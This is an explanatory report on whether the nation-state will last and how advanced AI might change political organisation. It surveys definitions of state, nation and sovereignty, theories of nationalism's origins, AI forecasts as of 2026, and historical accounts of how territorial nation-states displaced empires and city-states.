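# The future of the nation-state, and how AI could change the political organisation of societies

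## What a nation-state is, and four ways it could end

A nation-state is a state whose right to rule rests on acting for one nation within fixed borders. Japan and Poland are textbook examples. States that make some version of this claim now govern almost all land outside Antarctica. This arrangement is recent. In 1750 most people lived under emperors, kings, princes or chiefs who held power by inheritance, conquest or religious office, and few would have found it odd if their ruler spoke another language. Nation-states became the norm over the next two centuries, as empires broke up in the Americas, then in Europe, then in Asia and Africa.

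Long before computers mattered to politics, political theorists argued about whether the nation-state would last. The prospect of very capable artificial intelligence has given every side new arguments. Some expect AI to strengthen governments, while others expect companies, online communities or a single world power to displace them. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words differently, so this section starts with definitions.

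### State, nation and sovereignty

Most political scientists start from the definition of the state that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber defined the state by the means peculiar to it, physical force, because he thought it could not be defined by its aims. A state is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Others, such as nightclub bouncers and boxers, may use force only so far as the state permits. The word "successfully" makes statehood a matter of degree. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner gave the example of Iraq under British tutelage after the First World War, which was still recognisably a state even though it tolerated raids between tribes, provided that the raiders reported to the nearest police station before and after each raid.

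Weber also listed three grounds on which people accept a ruler: tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in the validity of law. The nation is not one of them, but rule based on law needs a source for that law, and in most modern constitutions the source is the nation or the people.

A nation is harder to define. David Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, starts from the French writer Ernest Renan, who argued in 1882 that a nation needs a shared legacy of memories and a present wish to go on living together. Renan deliberately left out race, language and religion. Miller thinks his two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the Amish meet both and are a religious community, not a nation. He adds that members of a nation must believe that something politically relevant sets them apart from their neighbours, and that this belief can't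 be wholly false. John Stuart Mill had written in 1861 that descent, language, religion, geography and, most strongly, a common political history could contribute to such a belief, though none was necessary or sufficient by itself. So a nation is a large group whose members believe they belong together, through shared culture, history or citizenship, and who often claim to govern themselves. Historians disagree about how old such groups are.

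Gellner defines nationalism as the principle that the political unit and the national unit should be congruent. A border can violate this principle by excluding some of the nation's members, enclosing foreigners, or both. He thought nationalists most resent being ruled by people of another nation. He also saw that the principle could never hold everywhere at once, because there are far more potential nations than there is room for workable states, and many of them live intermingled. A mixed territory can become uniform only if its rulers kill, expel or assimilate the other groups. Miller distinguishes a milder doctrine, cultural nationalism, whose followers want political institutions that protect their culture. Self-government within a larger federation might satisfy them.

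The remaining term is sovereignty, which Daniel Philpott defines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority is a right to command, not just the power to compel. Supreme authority ranks above all others in the territory, as the constitution of the United States ranks above the government of Pennsylvania. People are subject to a sovereign because of where they live, regardless of how they identify. Sovereignty also depends on other states recognising it and not interfering, and it can cover some matters and not others. Philpott's examples of sovereigns include kings, dictators, juntas, theocracies, the Communist Party and peoples ruling through constitutions.

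### How loosely real states fit

There would be few nation-states if each had to contain only one culture and all of its members. Belgium joins a Dutch-speaking north to a French-speaking south, with a small German-speaking community in the east, and since the 1990s its constitution has described it as a federal state made up of communities and regions. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and India has more Muslim citizens than most Muslim-majority countries. A nation can also be split between states. From 1948 two Korean states each claimed to act for a single Korean nation, and North Korea's leader renounced that claim only recently. Some nations have no state, and a libertarian encyclopedia's article, also titled *Nationalism*, gives the Kurds and the Tibetans as examples. Most Kurds live in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and they are a minority in each.

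Yet states without a single culture also claim to represent a nation. Belgium's constitution declares that all powers emanate from the nation, and India's opens in the name of "the people of India" and pledges the unity of the nation. Mill used Belgium as an example of a country whose people felt a common nationality despite having two languages, though a century and a half of Flemish and Walloon politics has since strained that feeling.

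The claim is the more useful test when asking whether the nation-state will last. Nearly every government makes it, including those that don't mean it. As Miller points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, undemocratic rulers pay lip service to popular sovereignty by holding rigged elections, which would be pointless if nobody cared about the claim. The drawback of the test is that a claim can become empty without any change as visible as a moved border. A government that has stopped depending on its nation may keep the flag and the anthem for generations.

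### Four questions in one

"Will the nation-state persist?" runs together four questions, and people who seem to disagree about the answer have often picked different ones.

1. Do today's particular states survive? Nigeria, Spain or Indonesia could last, merge with a neighbour, break up or fall to a conqueror.
2. Does acting for a nation remain the main ground of legitimate rule? Governments could come to justify themselves by religion, dynasty, ideology or plain competence.
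3. Does territory remain the basis of rule? Authority could instead follow a person's membership of some group, wherever the person happened to live.
4. Do many independent states remain? One government might come to rule everybody.

Political authority has often rested on something other than nation or territory. Philpott names kinship, religion, tribe and feudal ties as principles that have bound people to an authority at other times. His clearest contrast with territorial rule is a wandering tribe, which keeps the same leaders wherever it goes. Some non-territorial rules survive inside modern states. In most of India, the law on marriage and inheritance depends partly on whether a person is Hindu, Muslim, Christian or Parsi, so neighbours can live under different rules. India still counts as territorial because the state decides how far these differences go. Unlike these arrangements,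 a single world government has no precedent.

The answers are only partly independent. If one government came to rule the world, at most one of today's states could survive as an independent state. But every state now on the map could also vanish without a world government, if just as many new ones replaced them. A world government could also keep the other two features, by dividing the planet into districts and ruling people by residence, and by claiming to act for all nations jointly, as some federations do on a smaller scale.

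The end of the Soviet Union shows that a state can collapse while the nation-state survives as a form of political organisation. In December 1991 one of the two most powerful states in the world ceased to exist, and fifteen states replaced it. Its ruling party had justified its power by a theory of class and history, while the successors mostly justified theirs by the nation whose name they carried. The borders between Soviet republics became international frontiers almost unchanged, so rule by territory continued, and the number of independent states rose.

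Even the end of a state can be legally complicated. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over its seat on the United Nations Security Council and presented itself as the same legal person under a new name. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania maintained that they were restoring states that the Soviet Union had illegally occupied in 1940, and that had therefore never legally ceased to exist. Russia's government has since disputed whether Ukraine is a separate nation or a region of Russia, an argument that would have little purpose if nationhood gave no right to rule.

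The European Union is an example of political change with almost no deaths. It began in the early 1950s, when six states placed their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. The union now has twenty-seven members, which govern their own defence but make trade policy together, and most share a currency. Philpott's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as pooling sovereignty, meaning that the members are no longer absolutely sovereign but the union does not replace them. The nation remained the source of authority. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution in national referendums in 2005, and British voters chose to leave the union in 2016.

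The European case makes it less clear what "independent" means in the question about many states. States could pool so much of their authority that nobody would sensibly count them as separate, and there is no agreed threshold. The right to leave is a reasonable place to draw the line. Britain had that right and used it. The American states, several of which also began as separate polities, do not have it. The Supreme Court held in 1869 that Texas could not leave the United States by its own decision alone. By this measure the European Union is still many states, although the Treaty of Lisbon, which wrote the exit procedure into EU law, also deepened the pooling.

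An absolute monarchy gives the opposite combination, a sovereign state whose authority doesn't come from a nation. Saudi Arabia has borders, an army, recognition from other states and supreme authority at home. Its Basic Law of 1992 derives the government's authority from the Quran and the Prophet's example and reserves the throne for descendants of the kingdom's founder. Miller remarks that a person can love his country and still believe that its king rules by divine right, whereas a nationalist sees the nation as the ultimate source of authority. The Saudi government has put growing effort into promoting a national identity, however, so the early modern monarchies of Europe are clearer examples. Their theorists, such as Jean Bodin in 1576, worked out the doctrine of sovereignty with a king in mind, and their rulers could acquire a province by marrying its heiress. A map of a world of such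 monarchies would look much like a modern one, so states could stop basing their rule on acting for a nation without any border moving.

### AI by late 2026, and the length of the long run

Most arguments that AI will change the answers concern systems that do not yet exist, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Existing systems already outperform people at some tasks. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. Specialists in computer-checked proof certified it a day later. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that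 no human yet fully understands it. But Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that AI still lacks the ability to learn continually from new experience, dependable memory, and reasoning that avoids elementary mistakes.

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. Hassabis, who means the full range of human cognitive abilities, now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the AI Futures Project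 reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the slow end and uses a demanding definition: a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, said 2047.

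There is some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and accurate forecasts of next year's software are weak evidence that the same people can forecast 2050.

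Hassabis's date and the median expert's are about two decades apart. For a government drafting a budget or a treaty, that is the difference between an emergency and a distant worry. It matters less for the future of political forms, which this report considers over periods from a few decades to thousands of years and beyond. Over decades, the question is usually whether a particular state will survive. Over centuries, it is whether the nation will remain the general basis of legitimacy, as it has been for only about 200 years. Over thousands of years, even rule by territory and the existence of many states are uncertain. Beyond that, no past political order has lasted long enough to serve as a precedent, so a forecast has to rest on an argument about what would hold an order in place or break it up.

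## Whether nations and nationalism are recent

The nation-state is recent, but historians have long disputed whether nations are older. The answer matters for the future because people often reason that what began recently will end soon. Modernists hold that nations and nationalism arose with social changes that began around the late eighteenth century. Perennialists hold that some nations existed in the Middle Ages or in antiquity. Ethnosymbolists hold that modern nations are new, but that their builders drew on much older ethnic myths, memories and symbols. Many nationalists believe that humanity is naturally divided into nations, but few historians now defend that view.

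Gellner, a modernist, compared asking whether nations have a premodern past to asking whether Adam had a navel. If God made Adam directly, Adam didn't need one, though God might have given him one anyway. In his posthumous book *Nationalism* (1997), Gellner answered that some nations have real navels, most have navels that nationalists invented for them, and some have none and do perfectly well. His example of the last kind was the Estonians. At the start of the nineteenth century, they had no name for themselves except the people who lived on the land. They had their own state by 1918, and the ethnographic museum in Tartu came to hold about one object for every ten Estonians.

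### The modernist case

Gellner's theory starts with farming societies, where some people can read but never all (Gellner 1983, *Culture in Agrarian Society*). Culture in these societies marks rank, so lords, priests and peasants are supposed to speak and dress differently, and a ruler gains nothing by making his peasants resemble him. Political boundaries therefore don't follow cultural ones, and political units are usually either smaller than a culture, like a village or city-state, or far larger, like an empire.

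Gellner (1983), in *Industrial Society*, sets out how industry changes this. An industrial society depends on continual growth, which keeps changing the jobs that exist. Children therefore can't count on inheriting their parents' occupations, and adults may have to retrain. Retraining is quick only if everyone has first had the same general education, much as an army gives all recruits basic training before it makes some of them signallers. Work also shifts from moving things to exchanging messages, often with strangers. Strangers on the telephone can't see each other's gestures and don't know each other's families, so they need an explicit, standard language.

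Villages and families can't teach all this. It takes primary schools whose teachers went to secondary schools, whose teachers went to universities, and Gellner thought only a state could pay for and control such a system. Culture thus becomes the state's responsibility. It also becomes each person's most valuable asset, because somebody who speaks the wrong language, or whom the majority won't accept, is shut out of good jobs and equal treatment. Such a person can assimilate, emigrate, put up with it, or become a nationalist and agitate for a state in which his own culture is the official one. Gellner concluded that control of legitimate education now matters more than the monopoly of legitimate force, which Max Weber had used to define the state.

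In *Nationalism*, Gellner accepted that industry wears away local differences but argued that it merges local cultures into several large ones. Nineteenth-century liberals and Marxists had broadly expected one world culture and no nationalism. Some cultures already had writing, schools and admirers, and they absorbed the dialects around them. Industry also reached different places at different times. Latecomers who shared a state with people already rich and educated faced crushing competition, so if they could distinguish themselves culturally, they did better to secede and develop in a state of their own. Their intellectuals had a more personal motive, since a new state would need ministers, professors and judges.

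Some of the dates do not fit this theory well. Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, when they had hardly any factories, and Gellner admitted that Balkan nationalism was a serious problem for him. He suggested that mountain revolts, common at the edges of empires, became national there because the rebels were Christians, their overlords were Muslims, and new Western ideas spread easily among Christians, but he conceded that this was an ad hoc addition. The theory also describes industrial work as handling messages, which fits an office in 1980 much better than a cotton mill in 1830. The timing of compulsory schooling is another difficulty. Britain industrialised first but made school attendance compulsory throughout England and Wales only in 1880, whereas Prussia ordered it in 1763, when it was still overwhelmingly rural. Prussia's rulers wanted disciplined subjects and soldiers,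 and the sociologist Daniele Conversi has criticised Gellner for neglecting the role of armies in making populations uniform.

The historian Benedict Anderson's version of modernism starts with printing rather than industrialisation. He set it out in *Imagined Communities* (1983), whose publisher has reissued the central chapter as *The Origins of National Consciousness* (2020). Printers were among the earliest capitalists and wanted as many customers as possible. Europe's presses had produced at least 20 million books by 1500 and perhaps 200 million by 1600. Printers first sold to the few people who read Latin, but had saturated that market after about 150 years. Most people knew only their mother tongue, and the Reformation showed how well books in such languages could sell. Luther's works made up at least a third of all German-language books sold between 1518 and 1525.

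Printing in every dialect would not have been profitable, so printers gathered related dialects into a much smaller number of print-languages. People from distant provinces who could hardly follow each other's speech could now read the same page. They became aware of a large but limited public of fellow readers whom they would never meet, which Anderson saw as the embryo of the nation. A nation is "imagined" in this sense, not in the sense of being false. Print slowed language change, so seventeenth-century texts stayed readable and the nation could look ancient. It also raised the standing of dialects close to the printed form, while others came to sound like bad German or bad English. In another chapter, *Cultural Roots*, Anderson (1991) pointed to tombs of Unknown Soldiers, which he thought had no true precedent. People honour the man inside precisely because nobody knows who he was.

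Jan Słomka, a serf's son born in Austrian-ruled Galicia in 1842 who became mayor of his village, described almost exactly this process. He recalled in his memoirs that he had not known he was a Pole until he began to read books and newspapers. But print-languages can't be the whole explanation, as Anderson knew. The many nations of Spanish America share one print-language, and in some African states only a small minority use the official language. To explain nationalism in the Americas, Anderson pointed instead to colonial officials whose careers could not take them beyond their own province, and to local newspapers. The historian John Breuilly objected that all this may explain why some groups imagined themselves as nations, but not why anybody with power took notice.

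In *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), which he edited with Terence Ranger, Eric Hobsbawm argued that many customs that seem ancient were invented recently and deliberately. Many date from between 1870 and 1914, when mass electorates and workers' movements meant that European governments could no longer rely on old habits of obedience. The French Republic made 14 July its national holiday in 1880, put up monuments and taught a patriotic history in its new primary schools. Hobsbawm's *Nations and Nationalism since 1780* (1990) argued that states and nationalisms make nations, not the reverse. He doubted that anyone could identify a nation by objective criteria. In 1951, for example, a Tamil party in Ceylon claimed that Tamil speakers were a nation by history, language and territory, but in parts of that territory up to 41% of the population were Tamil speakers who preferred to call themselves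 Muslims.

### How few people spoke the national language

The figures that modernists quote most often concern language. Macmillan's *Making National Citizens*, a textbook chapter, says that about 2% of Italy's population spoke what became official Italian around unification in 1861. This is close to the linguist Tullio De Mauro's 1963 estimate of 2.5%, which counted mainly people with some secondary education, plus some Tuscans and Romans. The linguist Arrigo Castellani later put the share closer to a tenth, chiefly because he counted more Tuscans as speakers, since standard Italian grew out of their dialect. On all these estimates, about nine in ten Italians or more spoke something else at home.

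The French figures are less secure. Hobsbawm wrote that half the population spoke no French in 1789 and that only 12–13% spoke it correctly. The main contemporary source, the Abbé Grégoire's report of 1794, estimated that at least six million people, mostly in the countryside, knew no French, that about as many could not hold a sustained conversation in it, and that no more than three million spoke it purely. In a population of about 28 million, that is roughly a fifth with no French and another fifth with very little. Grégoire relied on replies to a questionnaire he had sent around the country, not a census, and he wanted the government to wipe out dialects, so he had a reason to make the problem look large. But an official survey of 1863 still found that in 8,381 of 37,510 communes, with about a quarter of the population, most people did not speak French.

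The historian Eugen Weber used that survey in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976). He described villages where people distrusted outsiders, measured land in local units and thought of France as somewhere else. In his account they became French mostly between 1870 and 1914, as roads and railways connected them to national markets, compulsory schools taught children French and showed them a map of the country, and military service mixed young men from different regions. Some teachers made a pupil caught speaking dialect wear a token of shame until he could pass it to another offender.

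Critics replied that Eugen Weber drew heavily on evidence from the poorest and most remote regions, and that peasants elsewhere had taken part in national politics by 1848. Peter Sahlins's *Boundaries* (1989) is a sharper challenge. It studies the Cerdanya, a Catalan-speaking valley in the Pyrenees that France and Spain divided in 1659. Villagers there learned to call themselves French or Spanish in quarrels over land and water, long before schools taught them to and without giving up Catalan.

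The language figures show less than modernists sometimes suggest. They show that governments had to create a common standard language, but people can believe they belong together without one, as the Swiss do. The figures do rule out the nationalist picture of a people who had always shared the national language and only needed to recognise that they were a nation. The idea of national belonging also spread strikingly fast. According to Macmillan, most ordinary Europeans had accepted it by the 1890s.

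### The case for older nations

John Armstrong's *Nations before Nationalism* (1982) traced ethnic identities through medieval Christendom and Islam, and argued that myths and symbols had kept groups distinct for centuries. But he conceded that these identities did not usually decide which states were legitimate. Anthony Smith, a former student of Gellner, developed a fuller theory in *The Ethnic Origins of Nations* (1986). Smith thought that most nations grew around an older ethnic core, which he called an *ethnie*. He defined this as a population with a name, a myth of common descent, shared memories, some common culture, a link with a homeland, and solidarity at least among its elite. Some cores, such as the Norman-English aristocracy, were small upper classes that drew in the classes below through law and administration. Others, such as the Jews and Armenians, included ordinary people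 through religion.

Smith argued against Hobsbawm that inventors of traditions can't make people accept them, and that the symbols which last are those that match existing memories. The Soviet Union supplies evidence for both men. Its rulers spent decades promoting a "Soviet people", but that identity was too weak to save the state. The national identities they taught in Uzbekistan and its neighbours, whose borders Soviet officials drew from 1924 onwards, did last. People in Central Asia already had ethnic ties, but they could have been grouped into nations in several other ways.

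Perennialists hold that nations themselves existed before the modern era. Adrian Hastings, a historian of the church, argued in *The Construction of Nationhood* (1997) that England was a nation-state before the Norman Conquest of 1066. He thought the Bible gave Christians a model of the nation in ancient Israel, a people with its own land, law and ruler, and that writing in vernacular languages spread this model. Anderson said that printing made nations in the late eighteenth century, and Hastings asked why the many books printed in the sixteenth century had not already done so.

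In a 2000 article, the sociologist Philip Gorski examined pamphlets, songs and sermons from the Dutch revolt against Spain, which began in the 1560s. Dutch writers compared their people to the Israelites, the king of Spain to Pharaoh and William of Orange to Moses. Gorski argued that this counts as nationalism by the modernists' own definitions, so they must change either the definitions or the date. Anderson had already named the Dutch Republic among the first important European states with neither a dynasty nor a single city at their centre, and he credited Protestantism and print. The Dutch case is therefore evidence against a starting date around 1789, but it gives some support to Anderson's explanation.

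Azar Gat makes the widest claim. In *Nations* (2013), written with Alexander Yakobson, he argues that ethnicity has been political for as long as states have existed. He counts ancient Egypt, China, Korea and Japan as early national states, and argues that ritual and the spoken word could create a sense of belonging together without print. Gellner took the empires of the past as proof that people didn't mind foreign rule. Gat replies that nearly all of these empires rested on a dominant ethnic core, and that most of the subject peoples were too weak to escape. It is hard to tell from the documents who is right, because peasants who accepted a foreign emperor left as few as peasants who hated him but could do nothing. Umut Özkırımlı, a critic of perennialism, also objects that its evidence comes from chronicles and religious texts whose effect on the masses is assumed.

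### Ancient Israel, England and Korea

Judea under Roman rule is the hardest ancient case for modernists to explain. The covenant with God bound ordinary people as well as priests, and they heard the law read in public and travelled to the same festivals in Jerusalem. They rose against Rome in 66 CE, when the rebels struck coins inscribed "Freedom of Zion", and a second large revolt followed in 132. Smith thought the Jews of this period perhaps came closer to the ideal type of a nation than anyone else in the ancient world, and even Gellner allowed that one might look there for the origins of nationalism. But the rebels differed from modern nationalists in where they thought authority came from. They wanted a Jewish state mostly because God had given the land and the law, and according to the historian Josephus some refused to accept any ruler except God.

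There is good early evidence of a national idea in England, but weaker evidence of who shared it. Bede wrote a history of a single English people in 731. In 1295 Edward I summoned the clergy to a parliament to raise money for war, telling them that the king of France meant to wipe the English language off the earth, which he presumably expected to alarm them. But the summons was in Latin and his court spoke French. Anderson notes that the language of government in England passed from Anglo-Saxon to Latin to Norman French, with English entering the courts only after 1362, and calls these "state" rather than national languages. A large share of the peasants were unfree tenants. In 1340 Edward III claimed the throne of France through his mother, which makes sense for a dynasty but not for a nation.

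Korea had a single state over most of the peninsula from the tenth century until Japan annexed it in 1910, and speech there was fairly uniform. Hobsbawm himself counted it among the rare historic states with an almost homogeneous population. When Japan invaded in 1592, volunteers formed "righteous armies", and the king issued a proclamation in the Korean alphabet, which commoners were more likely to be able to read than Chinese characters. The historian JaHyun Kim Haboush dated the birth of the Korean nation to that war. But officials normally wrote in classical Chinese, hereditary slaves may have made up a third of the population in the seventeenth century, and the modern Korean word for nation, *minjok*, came into general use only in the early twentieth century.

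Whether each case counts as a nation depends on the definition. If a nation needs only a shared name, culture and history of common rule, all three qualify, and two of them had governments of their own for most of a thousand years. If most members must know of the nation and care about it, Judea during the revolts probably qualifies, while England in 1300 and Korea in 1600 are doubtful. The political scientist Walker Connor applied this test strictly and doubted that a country could count as a nation while most of its people could not vote. By that standard, Britain was not a nation until well into the nineteenth century at the earliest, which few people would accept.

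Very few early cases remain if the nation must also be the source of the right to rule. The Dutch have the best claim, because in 1581 their States General deposed Philip II on the ground that princes exist for the sake of their subjects. The general principle that every nation should have a state is certainly recent. When the powers redrew Europe's map at Vienna in 1815, they moved provinces between rulers without regard to the languages people spoke, and few people apart from the Poles protested on national grounds. Gellner observed that by 1918 hardly anyone dared speak against the principle.

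### From recent to temporary

Readers of the modernists often conclude that nationalism will pass because it is recent. The argument needs more premises than that:

1. Nationalism, as a general principle of legitimate rule, is about two centuries old.
2. It arose from conditions that are themselves recent.
3. Those conditions will disappear.
4. Nationalism can't survive without them.

The first premise is sound for the principle of nationalism, however old particular nations may be. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for most of that time few of them claimed to act for a nation, so societies can live without nationalism. This is evidence against the view that human nature requires it.

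Modernists accept the second premise but disagree about which conditions mattered, a question researchers can partly answer by comparing many countries statistically. Gellner thought that nationalism had shallow roots in the human mind but very deep roots in industrial society. Nationalism may therefore be very hard to remove from the society people live in, even if they could do without it.

The date at which nations arose does not support the third premise. Writing is about five thousand years old, and organised experimental science is about four hundred. People managed without either for most of the 300,000 years or so that our species has existed, but nobody takes this as a sign that writing or science will soon disappear. Both persist because they are useful and because so much else now depends on them. Age does not guarantee survival either. Slavery and hereditary monarchy were ancient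 and widespread, yet both lost most of their legitimacy in about two centuries.

The fourth premise can fail even if the third is true, because what starts an institution need not be what keeps it going. Anderson remarked that print-languages developed largely without anyone intending it, but that once they existed, governments could copy the model deliberately. Atatürk's government, for example, imposed the Latin alphabet on Turkish to strengthen national feeling at the expense of a wider Islamic identity. Estonia also counts against the fourth premise, because its nationalism outlasted half a century of Soviet rule despite having no pre-modern origins.

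Each theory therefore gives a different answer about the end of nationalism. If Gellner is right, nations will matter for as long as people's livelihood and standing depend on mastering a culture that a state's schools teach. Automation that left most people without work that depends on that culture would remove the cause he thought fundamental. Without such a change, he expected nationalism to become milder but not to vanish, because rich people with secure prospects seldom want to fight and because he thought neighbouring industrial peoples were coming to share the same ideas in different words. He did not expect migrants from distant cultures to converge in this way, and he warned that when a state collapses, ethnic movements are among the quickest ways to rebuild solidarity. He also hoped, but did not predict, that authority would pass upwards to bodies that could control weapons and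 pollution, and downwards to regions that ran schools and welfare. His theory suggests that some new nations would form if regions ran the schools in their own languages.

Anderson's account implies that the community people imagine could change if they came to share their news, arguments and stories mainly with others across language borders. This is uncertain, since English already links readers in dozens of countries who have not become one nation. On Hobsbawm's view, nations depend on states teaching people to belong to them, so they should weaken when states stop doing so or lose power to larger bodies. Poland is hard to explain on this view because it had no state between 1795 and 1918, yet its nation survived and came to include peasants such as Słomka, largely without a friendly government to teach them.

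Smith would expect ethnic myths and memories to outlast any particular economy, so later politicians could draw on them again even after the nation-state disappeared. Gat's view implies the most durable loyalties, since he thinks humans evolved to prefer their own kin and culture. But the ancient world he describes was full of nations and still ruled largely by empires. If he is right that ethnic loyalty persisted under such rule for thousands of years, it could also persist under a future empire, and how old nations are is little guide to how long they will have states of their own.

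## Why nation-states replaced empires, kingdoms and city-states

Today's nation-states are the result of two changes. Between about 1300 and 1800, government by rulers with supreme authority within fixed territories became the norm in Europe, replacing leagues of towns, city-states and the overlapping powers of lords, bishops and emperors. From the late eighteenth century onwards, governments all over the world came to justify their rule in the name of a nation. The reasons for these changes matter for the future because the conditions that favoured nation-states can change.

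### How territorial states beat their rivals

The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of this change, which he summed up in 1975 as "war made the state, and the state made war". A king who wanted to beat his neighbour needed soldiers and money to pay them. To collect the money, he needed officials who knew who owned what, courts to settle tax disputes, and men to deal with people who refused to pay. These officials stayed when the war ended, so the king could fight the next one on a larger scale. In seventeenth-century Brandenburg-Prussia, the officials the ruler appointed to supply his army soon collected his taxes too, and later ran much of the civil government. Rulers who built nothing similar tended to lose land to those who did. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

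In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly added that rulers raised the means for war in different ways. Russia's tsars had few rich towns, so they forced landlords and serfs to provide soldiers and supplies. Venice and the Dutch Republic had little land but many merchants, and could borrow money to hire troops. France and England had both peasants and merchants, which worked best once armies became too large to hire. Subjects resisted their rulers' demands, and Tilly thought that parliaments, legal rights and eventually welfare payments were partly concessions that rulers made in return for taxes and recruits.

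The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt starts from trade instead. In *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994), he describes how medieval long-distance merchants had to deal with overlapping courts, unwritten local customs, and coins and weights that changed from place to place. By about 1300, three new kinds of organisation offered something better: territorial states such as France, leagues of towns such as the Hanseatic League in northern Europe, and the Italian city-states. The towns did very well at first, but by about 1650 territorial states had pulled ahead. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt rejects the familiar explanation that these states were simply bigger and better at war.

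He argues that states were better at making their own members cooperate. A league of towns had no fixed borders and nobody clearly in charge, so each town could enjoy the league's privileges while leaving others to pay for them, and foreign rulers could not tell whom its promises bound. During a quarrel with the Hanseatic League in the 1460s, for example, the English government seized the goods of Hanseatic merchants in London. The League's defenders replied that it was not a corporation and had no common seal or treasury, so one town could not answer for another. That may have been a good legal defence, but it also showed why the League was a poor treaty partner. Cologne meanwhile made its own arrangement with the English king, and the League expelled it.

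City-states had borders but often lacked a clear hierarchy within them. Florence, for example, took Pisa in 1406 and ruled it as a conquest, and Pisa broke away as soon as a French army entered Italy in 1494. A king who could overrule local powers could more easily standardise coins and measures, and could commit all his subjects to an agreement. Kings therefore preferred to deal with other kings. Merchants and towns moved their allegiance to territorial states, and the rulers of other political organisations copied those states.

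Spruyt accepts that better internal organisation went with a greater capacity for war, so the two accounts overlap. His better explains why small states could survive, as hundreds of tiny German territories did until Napoleon's time, although larger armies surrounded them. Tilly's better explains why states kept growing more bureaucratic even where they had no leagues or city-states to compete with. If Tilly is right, a new political form would need to be better at turning wealth into armed force to replace the nation-state. On Spruyt's account, it could also succeed by being better at making its members follow its rules and keeping its promises to outsiders.

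### The Peace of Westphalia

Many writers date the system of sovereign states to 1648, when the treaties of Münster and Osnabrück, together known as the Peace of Westphalia, ended the Thirty Years' War. Osiander (2001) argued in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* that scholars who ask whether the "Westphalian system" is ending are comparing the present with a largely imaginary past, an image he traces to the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. E-International Relations' *A Critical Reflection on Sovereignty in International Relations Today* follows him in noting that the treaties do not explicitly set out the principles of exclusive authority and non-interference now called Westphalian.

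Some terms of the Peace of Westphalia limited the sovereignty of German princes. They could make alliances with foreign powers, but not against the emperor, and they remained subject to the courts of the Holy Roman Empire, which lasted until 1806. The treaties also limited a prince's power to change his subjects' religion, and made France and Sweden guarantors of the settlement, which gave foreign governments a legal reason to intervene in Germany. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, found that the phrase "Westphalian system" came to stand for state sovereignty, territory and non-intervention only from the late 1960s.

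There was no single date on which sovereign states took over. They shared the world with empires, tribal confederacies and chartered companies for centuries, and even in 1900 independent states governed less than half of the globe, according to *From Empire to Nation-State* (Wimmer and Min, 2006). The fact that governments now share power with companies and international bodies therefore does not by itself show that a 350-year-old order is breaking down, because that order never consisted of sovereign states alone.

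### How the nation-state spread

In 1816 empires ruled about half of the world's land, and dynastic kingdoms, tribal confederacies, city-states and others ruled nearly all the rest. The sociologists Wimmer and Feinstein tested explanations for the shift to nation-states in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* (2010). They followed the territories of 145 of today's states from 1816 until each became a nation-state, or until 2001 if it had not. By 2001, 139 had become nation-states and the other six were still absolute monarchies. The study left out most very small states, as well as Britain, France, Haiti and Paraguay, which had become nation-states before 1816.

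Wimmer and Feinstein count a territory as a nation-state once it controlled its own foreign policy and had a written constitution that based the state on a national community of equal citizens, with some institution to represent them. The institution didn't have to be a freely elected parliament, so states whose dictators ruled in the people's name qualified. By 2000 over 95% of independent states met this definition, while fewer than half were democracies. The United States met it only after abolishing slavery, although Wimmer and Feinstein also name it among the models that others copied.

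Wimmer and Feinstein used event history analysis, a method medical researchers use to study survival. Medical researchers record which patients die each year and what condition every patient was in the year before, then estimate how much a factor such as smoking raises the risk of death in any given year. In this study, territories take the place of patients, and the event is becoming a nation-state. The main test used about 16,500 records, one for each year that each territory was at risk, and the event occurred in only about one in a hundred of them. The table converts the estimates into changes in the odds of becoming a nation-state in a given year, with the other conditions held constant.

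| Condition | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| An organisation claiming to represent the nation exists | about 3 times as high |
| Each further year since its foundation | 0.7% higher |
| Each war in the territory during the previous year | 62% higher |
| Each war elsewhere in the same empire during the previous year | 35% higher |
| Each nation-state created next door in the past five years | 67% higher |
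| Each nation-state created in the same empire in the past five years | 13% higher |

These effects multiply. Suppose a territory has a 0.5% chance of becoming a nation-state in a given year. If it then acquires a national organisation, goes through a war, and two of its neighbours become nation-states, the chance rises to about 6% a year, which adds up to a large chance over a decade.

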